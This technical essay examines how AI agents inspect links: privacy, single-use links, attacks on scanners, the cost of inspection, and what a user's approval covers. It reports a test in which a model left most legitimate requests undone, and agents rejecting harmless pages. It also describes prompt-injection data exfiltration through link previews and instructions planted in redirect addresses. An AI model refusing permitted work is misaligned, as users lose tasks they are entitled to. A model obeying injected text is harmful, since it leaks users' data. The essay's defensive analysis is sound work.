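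Rate limits become a problem when an agent resolves many links at once. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh and Karger, 2024) describes a tool that marks links according to whether people the reader trusts have judged the linked pages accurate, so it has to find out where every link on the page ends. The designers had three reasons for not leaving this to a central server. The server could make only a limited number of requests in parallel, so readers would have to wait. Websites might start refusing requests that all came from a few machines. And a reader's browser can open some links that the server can't, such as those behind a paywall.

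They therefore had each reader's browser follow most of the links and send the results to a shared store, so the next reader could look up the destination. The paper gives no figures for the delay or for how much the store saved. A company that runs many agents could copy this design, but a stored destination can be out of date, and whoever runs the store gets a record of the links its users encounter.

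Inspecting links can also use up someone else's rate limit. Auth0's *Login Links in Emails and Safe Links Scanners* describes marketing emails that link to sites where a login starts automatically. When security scanners opened the links in a mass mailing, they could trigger so many login requests that the service stopped accepting them, and real users had to wait until the limit recovered. A company's agents could cause the same problem if they all inspected the links in the same newsletter.

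### What the request reveals

Requesting a link to inspect it gives the site the full URL, including any customer number or code that identifies an email's recipient, and the IP address of the machine that made the request. The agent can't take this information back if it then finds that the site is untrustworthy. OpenAI's index of public URLs avoids this problem for the URLs it contains, because the software checks the URL against the index before making any request.

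Redirects can spread the information to more companies. Koop and colleagues studied redirect tracking, which works as follows:

1. A page links to a tracking company's address instead of the page the reader wants.
2. The browser opens the tracking address as though it were the destination. The company can now read or set a cookie, a small piece of data by which a site recognises a returning browser.
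3. The company forwards the browser to the real destination, sometimes through other trackers that do the same.

Browsers can block cookies from companies whose content is embedded in another site's page. That setting does not stop redirect tracking, because the browser briefly visits the tracker's own site during the redirect.

The researchers used an automated browser to click 953,603 links on the 50,000 most popular websites and recorded 108,435 redirect chains that involved at least one additional domain. That is about 11 chains per 100 clicks, but the rate for all links is probably lower because the browser clicked only links to other sites. On 11.6% of the sites, at least one link led through one of the 100 most common redirecting domains. Not all of these domains track people. The shortening service goo.gl never set a cookie, although bit.ly set one in nearly every chain where it appeared.

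An agent working in the user's own browser would send the user's cookies as it followed redirects, so a tracker could add every link the agent inspected to the user's profile, including links the user never chose to open. A fetch tool that keeps no cookies reveals less, although the address itself may still identify the user.

Some tracking links contain the final address in readable form, so software can extract it and go there directly without sending the tracker a request. Koop and colleagues recommend that browsers do this. It doesn't work for short links.

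### What link previews show about automatic inspection

Chat apps have opened links automatically for years to show a title and picture beside them. For Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020), two researchers tested popular apps by sending links to a server they controlled. The apps differed in which machine opened the link:

| What opens the link | Examples from 2020 | Who learns something |
|---|---|---|
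| Nothing | Threema, TikTok, WeChat | Nobody |
| The sender's device | iMessage, WhatsApp, Viber | The site learns the sender's network address |
| The recipient's device | Two apps that Mysk did not name | The site learns the recipient's network address, and so their approximate location, before they tap anything |
| The app company's server | Slack, Discord, Zoom, Twitter | The company's server receives the link and copies some or all of the content |

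An agent that inspects links in the user's own browser reveals the user's network address to the site, as a recipient's device does when it makes a link preview. A fetch tool in a data centre hides that address, as a messaging company's server does, but if the user gives it a private link to a contract or a medical record, the company that runs the tool gets a copy. To make previews, Discord's servers downloaded up to 15 MB of a file, and Slack's and LinkedIn's downloaded up to 50 MB, enough for most documents. Slack told Mysk that it kept previews for about 30 minutes, while several other companies did not say how long they kept the data.

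Some apps had no download limit. When the researchers sent a link to a 2.6 GB file through Instagram, several of Facebook's servers fetched it at once and downloaded about 24.7 GB in total. Facebook said this was working as intended. An agent's inspection tool also needs a size limit, or one link could use up a user's data allowance.

Previews can also leak data after an agent has finished its own checks. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that a prompt injection can make an agent put private data into a link in its reply. Without previews, the attacker gets the data only if the user clicks the link, but a messaging app that generates previews requests the address immediately and sends the data with it. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent people can use through messaging apps, was exposed in its default setup with Telegram.

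A check on the agent's fetch tool wouldn't cover link previews, because the messaging app makes the request. The remedy is to turn off previews for the agent's messages. OpenClaw has a setting for this, and Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passes on Rehberger's advice that software posting to Slack can turn them off message by message.

### When opening a link changes something

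Under the web's rules, reading a page should not change anything. *HTTP Semantics*, in the copy hosted by the Varnish software project, defines a request method as "safe" if it is essentially read-only. GET, the ordinary request for a page, is safe. The purpose is to let crawlers and other automated software open links without causing harm.

"Safe" describes only what the client asks for, and the server may still do other things. Almost every server logs the request, and opening an advertisement's link often charges the advertiser. Under the standard, the client isn't responsible for such effects. The standard also covers sites whose links perform actions, with an address such as "page?do=delete". The site's owner must ensure that a GET request to such an address doesn't delete anything, but the client can't tell whether the owner has done so.

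Opening a link to inspect it can use it up. Many services let people log in by clicking an emailed link that works only once. Stytch, which sells login software, explains that a company's security software may follow every link in an email before the employee sees it. The scanner's visit uses up the login link, so the employee's own click fails. *Safelinks process*, from the login company Auth0, describes the same failure with links that confirm an email address. A developer on the code-hosting site GitHub reported it for a customer whose email passed through a scanner from the security company Barracuda.

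Unsubscribe links have the same weakness. An email can include an unsubscribe address in its headers, which most readers never see, and anti-spam software often fetches every address there. Levine and Herkula (2017) explain in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* that the sender's server can't tell such a request from a person's click. Senders had therefore added a page with a confirmation button, assuming that only a person would press it.

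Levine and Herkula's standard lets senders offer one-click unsubscribing without that risk. The email program may send the unsubscribe request only with the user's consent, and it uses POST, the type of request used for submitting forms, so a scanner's GET request doesn't unsubscribe anyone. Spam Resource's *I love RFC 8058 and you should, too* (2022), by an email practitioner, reports that scanners were still triggering one-click links in message bodies. The practitioner had seen this many times but doubted it happened in the millions. It caused trouble mainly when a client's own executives stopped receiving the company's mail.

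These fixes depend on scanners being simple, because the more closely an inspection resembles a real visit, the more likely it is to have the same effects. In the GitHub discussion, one developer argued that a login link should require a second step on the page, such as clicking a button or running a script. A scanner that only downloads the page would do neither, but an agent inspecting it in a browser would run the script and might press "Confirm" to see what came next.

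### What a header-only request avoids and misses

An agent can inspect a link with a HEAD request, which asks for a page's headers without the page itself. Testing links is one of its common uses, according to the HTTP standard. The response includes the status code, the next address if the server redirects, and often the file's type and size. The agent can therefore follow HTTP redirects without downloading a large file, running scripts, using tokens on a page or reading instructions hidden in its text.

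A response to a HEAD request leaves out the page body, so it can't show where a refresh tag or script would send a browser, or whether the page imitates a sign-in page. Some headers may also be missing, because a server may omit any that it determines only while generating the body.

A link's redirect chain can depend on the type of request. *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web* (2020) tested the permanent links that academic publishers assign to papers, using several request methods. Chains of length one were much more common with plain GET requests than with the other methods, while Chrome most often produced chains of length three. An agent that inspects a link with one method and opens it with another may therefore follow a different chain from the one it inspected.

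A HEAD request still reveals the address and can still trigger an action. The forum post *Dealing with HEAD requests* warns developers that Outlook's scanner sends a HEAD request before the user's click sends a GET. If the link triggers an action and the site treats both requests the same way, the action runs twice. The post recommends acting only on GET. Someone on GitHub proposed a similar change for login links, but others pointed out that it would not help with scanners that load the whole page.

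Each deeper form of inspection keeps the costs of the one before it and adds others:

| Inspection | What the agent can learn | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the address only | The host, and sometimes a destination written in the link | Almost none |
| Send HEAD requests | HTTP redirects, status code, often the file type | Reveals the address, and can trigger badly designed links |
| Fetch the page without running scripts | Text and refresh tags | Tokens, and exposure to injected instructions |
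| Open the page in a browser | Script redirects and the page's appearance | More time, more information for trackers, and actions that scripts trigger |

### How a destination can attack its inspector

Inspection software has to process whatever the destination returns. In *Never Trust Your Victim*, Valenza, Costa and Armando (2020) examined 78 scanning systems to test whether a website could use its responses to attack the person checking it. The systems included security scanners, tools that identify a server's software, and redirect checkers, which show where a short link leads.

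Most such tools display their findings as a web page. If a tool copies text from the server's response into that page without making it harmless, the server can insert a script that runs in the user's browser. The researchers tested for this in two stages:

1. They had each tool scan a server they controlled, which put unique strings of characters in different parts of its responses. If a string appeared in the tool's report, the server could control that part of the report.
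2. They replaced the string with a harmless test script. If the script ran when the report opened, the tool was vulnerable.

Of the 78 tools, 67 passed on text from the server and 36 (46%) ran the script. The tools were all free or had a trial version, so the rate may differ for scanners that large companies buy. The researchers showed that the flaw in Metasploit Pro, a well-known security-testing product, could give an attacker full control of the computer running the scan. Rapid7, which makes Metasploit Pro, fixed the flaw in May 2020.

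The tools were much more careful with the page than with the headers:

| Part of the response | Tools that passed it on | Tools that ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| The address of the next hop | 59 | 21 |
| The name of the server's software | 51 | 26 |
| The body of the page | 14 | 1 |

Many tools never displayed the body, and the developers of those that did usually expected it to contain code. Fewer developers seem to have expected an attack in a redirect address. Valenza and colleagues gave the example of CheckShortURL, a redirect checker. Its report could send someone to the phishing site even though they had pasted in the short link to avoid visiting it.

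An agent faces a similar risk when a redirect address enters the model's input, because whoever controls the server can write instructions into that address. A header-only check therefore reduces exposure to injected instructions but does not eliminate it. Software could reduce it further by giving the model only the host name of each hop, which leaves less room for instructions.

Inspecting a link in a browser also carries the older risk of running a stranger's code. Mysk found that the servers making previews for Instagram and LinkedIn ran scripts from the linked pages for at least 20 seconds. The researchers' script did nothing harmful. An agent that opens unfamiliar pages in a browser should use an isolated one, without access to the user's accounts or files.

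### False alarms and warning fatigue

When an inspection wrongly rejects a link, the user loses whatever the link was for. In the forum thread *Magic link flagged by Outlook as "Unsafe"*, a developer reports that Outlook blocked genuine login links that worked in Gmail, and another describes similar trouble with users at banks and insurance companies. These anecdotes show that such errors happen, but not how often.

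At GPT-4.1's rates in Ji and Kim's test, an agent that inspected 1,000 harmless pages would reject 29 and ask its user about roughly 220. Caution can block much more legitimate work when the agent decides alone. In Ahmed and colleagues' inbox test, Claude Opus 4.8 left most of the legitimate requests undone. But Wu and colleagues' one-sentence warning about scams prevented many of them and blocked few legitimate tasks. An inspection can also fail without finding anything wrong, because many sites refuse agents that give their real names.

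Asking the user about every doubtful link avoids wrong rejections but risks warning fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they stop considering them. In Li's Facebook data, users saw about a thousand routine notices about leaving the site for every warning about a suspicious link, yet they heeded most of the suspicious-link warnings. That is some evidence against severe fatigue, but the data cover only one month and don't show whether individual users became less careful over time. The notices also appeared on only about 5% of clicks, and an agent that asked about 22% of pages would interrupt more than four times as often.

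Users may also reject a protective tool that gets in their way. The browser add-on Ghostery used to block some redirect trackers, so people who clicked an affected link saw an error message instead of the page. According to Koop and colleagues, Ghostery stopped because this harmed the user experience. It now lets the redirect through and blocks the tracker's cookies. An agent's users may well be less patient than Ghostery's, who had installed the add-on for protection.

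### When inspection pays

A simple rule compares the expected benefit of inspection with these costs. It uses seven quantities, with all losses and costs in the same currency:

- p is the chance that the destination is harmful.
- d is the chance that inspection reveals the harm in time to prevent it.
- L is the loss if the agent acts on a harmful destination.
- c is the cost of the time and tokens.
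- s is the expected harm from the inspecting request itself, such as lost privacy or a used-up login link.
- f is the chance that inspection wrongly rejects a harmless destination.
- B is the cost of a task that the agent wrongly abandons.

If the agent acts without inspecting, its expected loss is p × L. If it inspects first, it pays c + s every time. It still suffers the harm it fails to detect, p × (1 − d) × L, and it loses some harmless tasks, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × f × B. Inspection is cheaper overall when

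p × d × L > c + s + (1 − p) × f × B

The table applies this to two tasks. All the inputs are invented, and both columns use the same p, d and f to show how much depends on what the agent does next.

| Quantity | Reading an article | Running a downloaded installer |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| d | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| L | $20 | $10,000 |
| c | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| s | $0.001 | $0.01 |
| f | 0.03 | 0.03 |
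| B | $0.50 | $5 |
| Expected benefit, p × d × L | $0.0014 | $0.70 |
| Expected cost, c + s + (1 − p) × f × B | $0.026 | $0.21 |

For the article, a separate inspection costs about 19 times as much as it saves. The estimated loss is only $20 because the agent is assumed to have no access to private data while it reads. With that access, a prompt injection in the article could do far more damage. For the installer, inspection saves more than three times what it costs.

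The source of the link can reverse the first result. With the other numbers unchanged, inspecting the article is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds about one in 540, and a link in an unexpected message might well be that risky. Inspecting the installer is worthwhile if the chance exceeds about one in 33,000.

False alarms account for more than half the cost in both columns, so a more accurate inspection would save more than a cheaper one. The result for the installer also depends on what the agent inspects. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts only text and PDF files, so it could read the download page but not the installer. If reading the page revealed a harmful installer only 10% of the time, the benefit would fall to $0.10 and inspection would cost more than it saved. The agent would need a different check, such as comparing the file's hash with one the makers published elsewhere.

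Some harm happens as soon as the agent makes the request, as when the address contains private data. Inspecting the destination can't prevent this harm, so d is zero and the agent has to judge the address alone. With single-use links, s can outweigh everything else. If replacing a used-up download link cost the user $5 in time and trouble, an inspection that was certain to use up the link would cost more than the $0.70 it was expected to save. The agent could avoid this cost by saving the file on its first visit, inspecting that copy, and installing it if it finds nothing wrong.

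## When a user approves a link, what has been approved?

Even if an agent could inspect links without effort or error, it would learn only where a link leads and what is there. It would still have to decide whether its user had approved what it found. A user who says "open this link and renew my parking permit" may have approved a name, a place, some particular content or a purpose.

Suppose the link is `https://parking.example/renew`. On Monday the user opens it, lands on `https://city.example/permits` and sees a form for an $80 residents' permit. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to open the link and complete the renewal. The table shows which of four possible changes the approval would still cover, depending on what the user approved.

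| What changed overnight | The name, `parking.example/renew` | The place, `city.example/permits` | The content, an $80 form | The purpose, renewing the permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city moved the same form to `permits.example` and updated the redirect | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The fee rose to $95 | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| The page now collects parking fines instead | Yes | Yes | No | No |
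| The link stopped working, and the agent found the form through a search | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Approval of exact content is the strictest of the four. A hash can enforce it for a file, but it suits few live pages, so the practical dispute is over whether the user approved the name, the place or the purpose. In many tasks the user has never opened the link, so they know its name and purpose but can't knowingly have approved its destination.

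### The confused deputy

The question matters because an agent may hold its user's logins, payment card and files. A website has access to none of these, but it can choose the address the agent visits next. When someone else leads a program to misuse its legitimate powers, the program is called a confused deputy.

The term comes from Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, who tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

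1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Staff wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use, so they gave it permission to write files in the system directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory.
4. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

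Hardy considers making the compiler check file names and rejects the idea. Blocking the whole directory would stop people who had a right to use it, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added another. The debugging code was correct until staff gave the compiler its second permission. The compiler then served "two masters" and had no way to state whose authority it was using for each file.

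Tymshare's first repair was a command that let a program "switch hats", choosing between its own authority and the user's. Some programs soon needed more than two sets of authority. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

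A web address is a name, like the one the user typed at Tymshare. When a site redirects an agent's browser, the site picks the next address and the browser adds any login cookies the user has for that address. *Cookies* (2025), the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard, describes this as a confused deputy problem and warns that a browser "might supply the authorization for a resource designated by the attacker". A redirect can also lead the agent to send its user's data to an address the attacker controls.

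The IETF suggests that sites consider putting a secret in the address itself, which turns the address into a capability. Someone who doesn't know the secret can't send anyone's browser to the page. But anyone who has the address can use it to get access, so an agent that passes such a link to an outside inspection service gives that service access too.

Lan and colleagues distinguish an AI agent from Hardy's compiler, whose problem was which master it was serving. An agent may serve only one person and still be unable to tell what that person intended, because the model receives the request and the text of web pages together. Switching hats would therefore only partly help an agent. It could read unfamiliar pages in a browser without logins and keep a second browser for approved actions, but text on a page might mislead it into switching to the second one.

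### The case for the claimed address

The claimed address is the one the user could see when they approved the link. Software can check it before sending anything and will get the same answer every time, so the user can predict what the agent will do.

It also makes the site's owner responsible, because the owner controls its redirects. A customer who trusts a bank already relies on the bank to choose its suppliers. Web pages work on a similar basis. In a draft of the standard on how browsers separate sites, Adam Barth explains that a page with a password form in effect declares that it "trusts the confidentiality of information sent to that URI".

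This argument is weaker when the owner doesn't accept the responsibility. Many sites leave their open redirects unfixed, and a shortening service doesn't vouch for the links its customers create. A complaint to the named site may also come too late to recover a payment sent elsewhere.

### The case for the resolved address

A password or a payment goes to the server at the resolved address, whatever the link looked like. If the user is worried about who receives them, the resolved address is the one to approve. If someone later points a short link at a new host, permission for the old address won't cover the new host, but permission for the short link would.

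Users often can't judge the address they are asked to approve. Someone who has never heard of a shop's payment processor will either refuse a legitimate payment or approve a name that means nothing to them. Approving a host can also allow too much, as happened when Claude Code's list included all of huggingface.co.

### The case for the purpose

Someone who wants a parking permit probably doesn't care which server hosts the form. If the user has approved the purpose, the agent can use the form on the city's new domain or find it again after the link breaks. The agent should also stop if the approved address now leads to a page for paying a fine, even though approval of the address alone would allow the payment.

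But the agent has to decide what serves the purpose, and a dishonest page can influence that decision. In *ScamWorld*, agents that noticed a risk but went ahead anyway often treated the user's request as permission for whatever the site required.

Users can reduce this danger by turning part of the purpose into limits that software enforces. If a user says "Renew the permit and spend no more than $100", the agent must still judge whether the form is genuine, but a payment tool can enforce the spending limit without any judgement.

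### A changed domain, a payment page and a short link

Suppose a company moves from `oldname.example` to `newname.example` and redirects its old links with code 301. If approving the old address also covers where it redirects, the agent can continue to the new site, but if approval is limited to the old host, the agent has to stop even though the redirect is harmless. The code is some evidence that the move is genuine. *HTTP Semantics*, the IETF's standard for web requests, defines it to mean that "future references to this resource ought to use one of the enclosed URIs".

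However, whoever controls the old domain can send that code. If the company let the domain expire and a stranger bought it, permission for the old address would cover the stranger's redirect too. An agent with permission for the purpose could look for confirmation that doesn't depend on the old domain, such as an earlier letter from the company announcing its new address.

Suppose a shop at `shop.example` sends its customers to pay at `pay.example`, which a processor runs for thousands of shops. Permission for the shop's address reasonably covers the processor the shop chose, but it would also cover an imitation if an attacker altered the shop's page. Permission for `pay.example` matches where the card number goes, but it could let the agent pay any of the other shops. Neither permission limits the agent to the purchase the user intended, so the agent should also check that the payment page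 shows the intended shop, goods and total.

For this step, shops may use code 303, which sends the customer to a different page after they submit a form. Under the HTTP standard, the new address is "not considered equivalent to the target URI". So even under the protocol, the shop's redirect doesn't make the processor's page part of the shop.

The third case is an email that says a parcel is waiting and gives a short link. Permission for the claimed address means very little here, because the address belongs to a service that anyone can use to forward visitors anywhere. The agent can compare the resolved address with the delivery company's real site.

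The purpose helps the agent judge a page only if it comes from the user. The email's sender supplies another purpose, perhaps paying a small delivery fee, but has no authority to give the agent a task. If the user asked when their coat would arrive, a page for entering card details falls outside the request wherever it is hosted. If the user said only "deal with this email", the agent has little to judge the page against and should ask the user.

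Permission for the purpose can give a sensible result in all three cases, but only if the agent judges well. The people who wrote the web's existing rules couldn't rely on software to judge a purpose, so they tied permission to addresses and kinds of request.

### HTTP and the redirected form

An earlier HTTP standard treated a user's approval as limited to the original address. Morris (2003), in a mailing-list discussion, quotes its rule for requests other than those that fetch a page or its headers. If such a request met a redirect, the browser "MUST NOT automatically redirect the request unless it can be confirmed by the user", because a redirect "might change the conditions under which the request was issued".

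A report on WebKit Bugzilla (2006), where developers track faults in the browser engine behind Safari, describes how someone could change Alice's data at her bank if she submits a form and her browser resends it to another server without asking her.

Morris opposed relaxing the rule but suggested that a server could declare its good intentions in a header. Browsers could then accept the declaration, or ask the user once and remember the approved server.

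Barth (2010) disputed the rule itself, arguing that the IETF should remove these redirects from the protocol if they were a vulnerability, and that leaving the decision to users was "security theater". Roy Fielding, an editor of the HTTP standard, replied that the benefits could justify such a redirect if the user had acknowledged it or set it up beforehand.

Both objections apply to agents. A user who sees a redirect warning may not know how to answer it, as Barth feared, but without a warning the data can go to someone the user never considered.

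The 2022 standard no longer requires confirmation and calls only for care, "since the user might not wish to redirect an unsafe request". *307 Temporary Redirect* describes a test in which Firefox and Chrome, like curl, sent a form again to the new address after a 307. An agent that is meant to get its user's consent before resending a form therefore has to obtain it itself.

### Browser rules on credentials

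Browsers separate content from different sites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port. The IETF's *The Web Origin Concept* (2011) describes an origin as a "scope of authority or privilege". Browsers separate cookies less strictly, matching them mainly by host and ignoring the port. When a redirect leads to a new site, the browser looks up the cookies it holds for that site and doesn't pass on the first site's cookies.

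Browsers used to give less protection to credentials that a program adds to a request. Van Kesteren (2019) noted that browsers copied them "from request to request", including across redirects. A developer, Rich Y, complained that a browser had forwarded a secret token to a different site, which then rejected the request.

The rule has since changed for the Authorization header, which usually carries such a token. Under the Fetch Standard from WHATWG, a browser standards group, a browser removes this header "the moment another origin is seen after the initial request".

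An agent's fetch tool may not follow this rule if it runs outside a browser. GitLab's *fetch*, a security advisory, describes how Deno, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, sent the header on to a second domain. The rule also doesn't cover a password that the agent types into a page, because the browser treats it as ordinary form data and sends it wherever the form points.

Removing the first site's credentials doesn't solve Hardy's problem either, because the browser may still add the user's login for the new site. Sites can restrict this with a cookie setting called SameSite. The browser never sends a "Strict" cookie with a request that comes from another site. It sends a "Lax" cookie with such a request only when the request opens a full page and uses a "safe" method such as GET.

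*Cookies* (Bingler, 2026), a later version of the cookie standard, applies these settings to an emailed link. A user reading webmail clicks a link to a secret project that they have permission to see. If the project site uses only Strict cookies, the user appears signed out and gets an error. Bingler recommends two cookies, one for "read" access that works when the user arrives from another site and a Strict one for "write" access. If the Strict cookie is missing, the site asks the user to sign in again before they can change anything.

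Under this arrangement, following a link lets the user look at the page but not act on it. An agent's permissions could work the same way, with a separate approval for any change. Some sites need an exception because their login process ends with a form sent from another site. For these sites, the cookie standard offers a looser setting for recently created cookies. Bingler describes this setting as a temporary measure.

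### OAuth and the return address

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an app limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing the password. It relies on redirects:

1. The app sends the user's browser to the account provider, along with a return address.
2. The user signs in and approves the access.
3. The provider redirects the browser to the return address with a code, which the app exchanges for an access token.

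Whoever controls the return address receives the code. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires apps to register their return addresses in advance. The provider "MUST utilize exact string matching" when it compares the address in a request with the registered one. The only exception is the port number for apps that receive the redirect on the user's own device.

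Some providers had accepted patterns instead. An app might register `https://*.somesite.example/*` to cover all its subdomains, but poorly written software could treat the first asterisk as "any characters" and accept `https://attacker.example/.somesite.example`. Even correct matching offers no protection if an attacker takes over a forgotten subdomain.

An exact match wouldn't help much if the approved page could then forward visitors to any address. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore add that apps "MUST NOT expose open redirectors", and place the same ban on providers. The user still approves the claimed address, but the ban addresses the main weakness of that approach by requiring the named site to control where it forwards people. An agent on the open web can't impose that requirement on the sites it visits.

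If a provider responded to the submitted sign-in form with a 307 redirect, the browser would resend the user's password to the app. Providers therefore "MUST NOT use the HTTP 307 status code for redirection" in this situation, and the guidance recommends 303 instead.

An attacker can still register an app with a phishing page as its return address. If the user notices something wrong and declines the request, the provider still redirects the browser to the phishing page, whose address exactly matches the registered one. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise providers to redirect automatically only to addresses they trust. For other addresses, they say providers may let the user decide.

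For access tokens, the guidance focuses on where the app will use them. A provider can restrict a token to one server. To guard against phishing, the restriction has to name "the actual URL" that the app contacts. If a counterfeit server obtains a token and tries to use it on the real server, the real server rejects the token because it names the wrong address. The guidance also recommends limiting tokens to particular actions, which lets a server check part of the user's purpose.

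Lodderstedt and colleagues considered a simpler plan, in which the provider would publish a list of safe servers and apps would send tokens only to those. They advised against it because research had found that many apps omit security checks or get them wrong. Restricting the token works even if the app makes a mistake, because the server enforces the limit. Similarly, a payment credential limited to one shop and $100 would keep those limits even if a misleading page fooled the agent.
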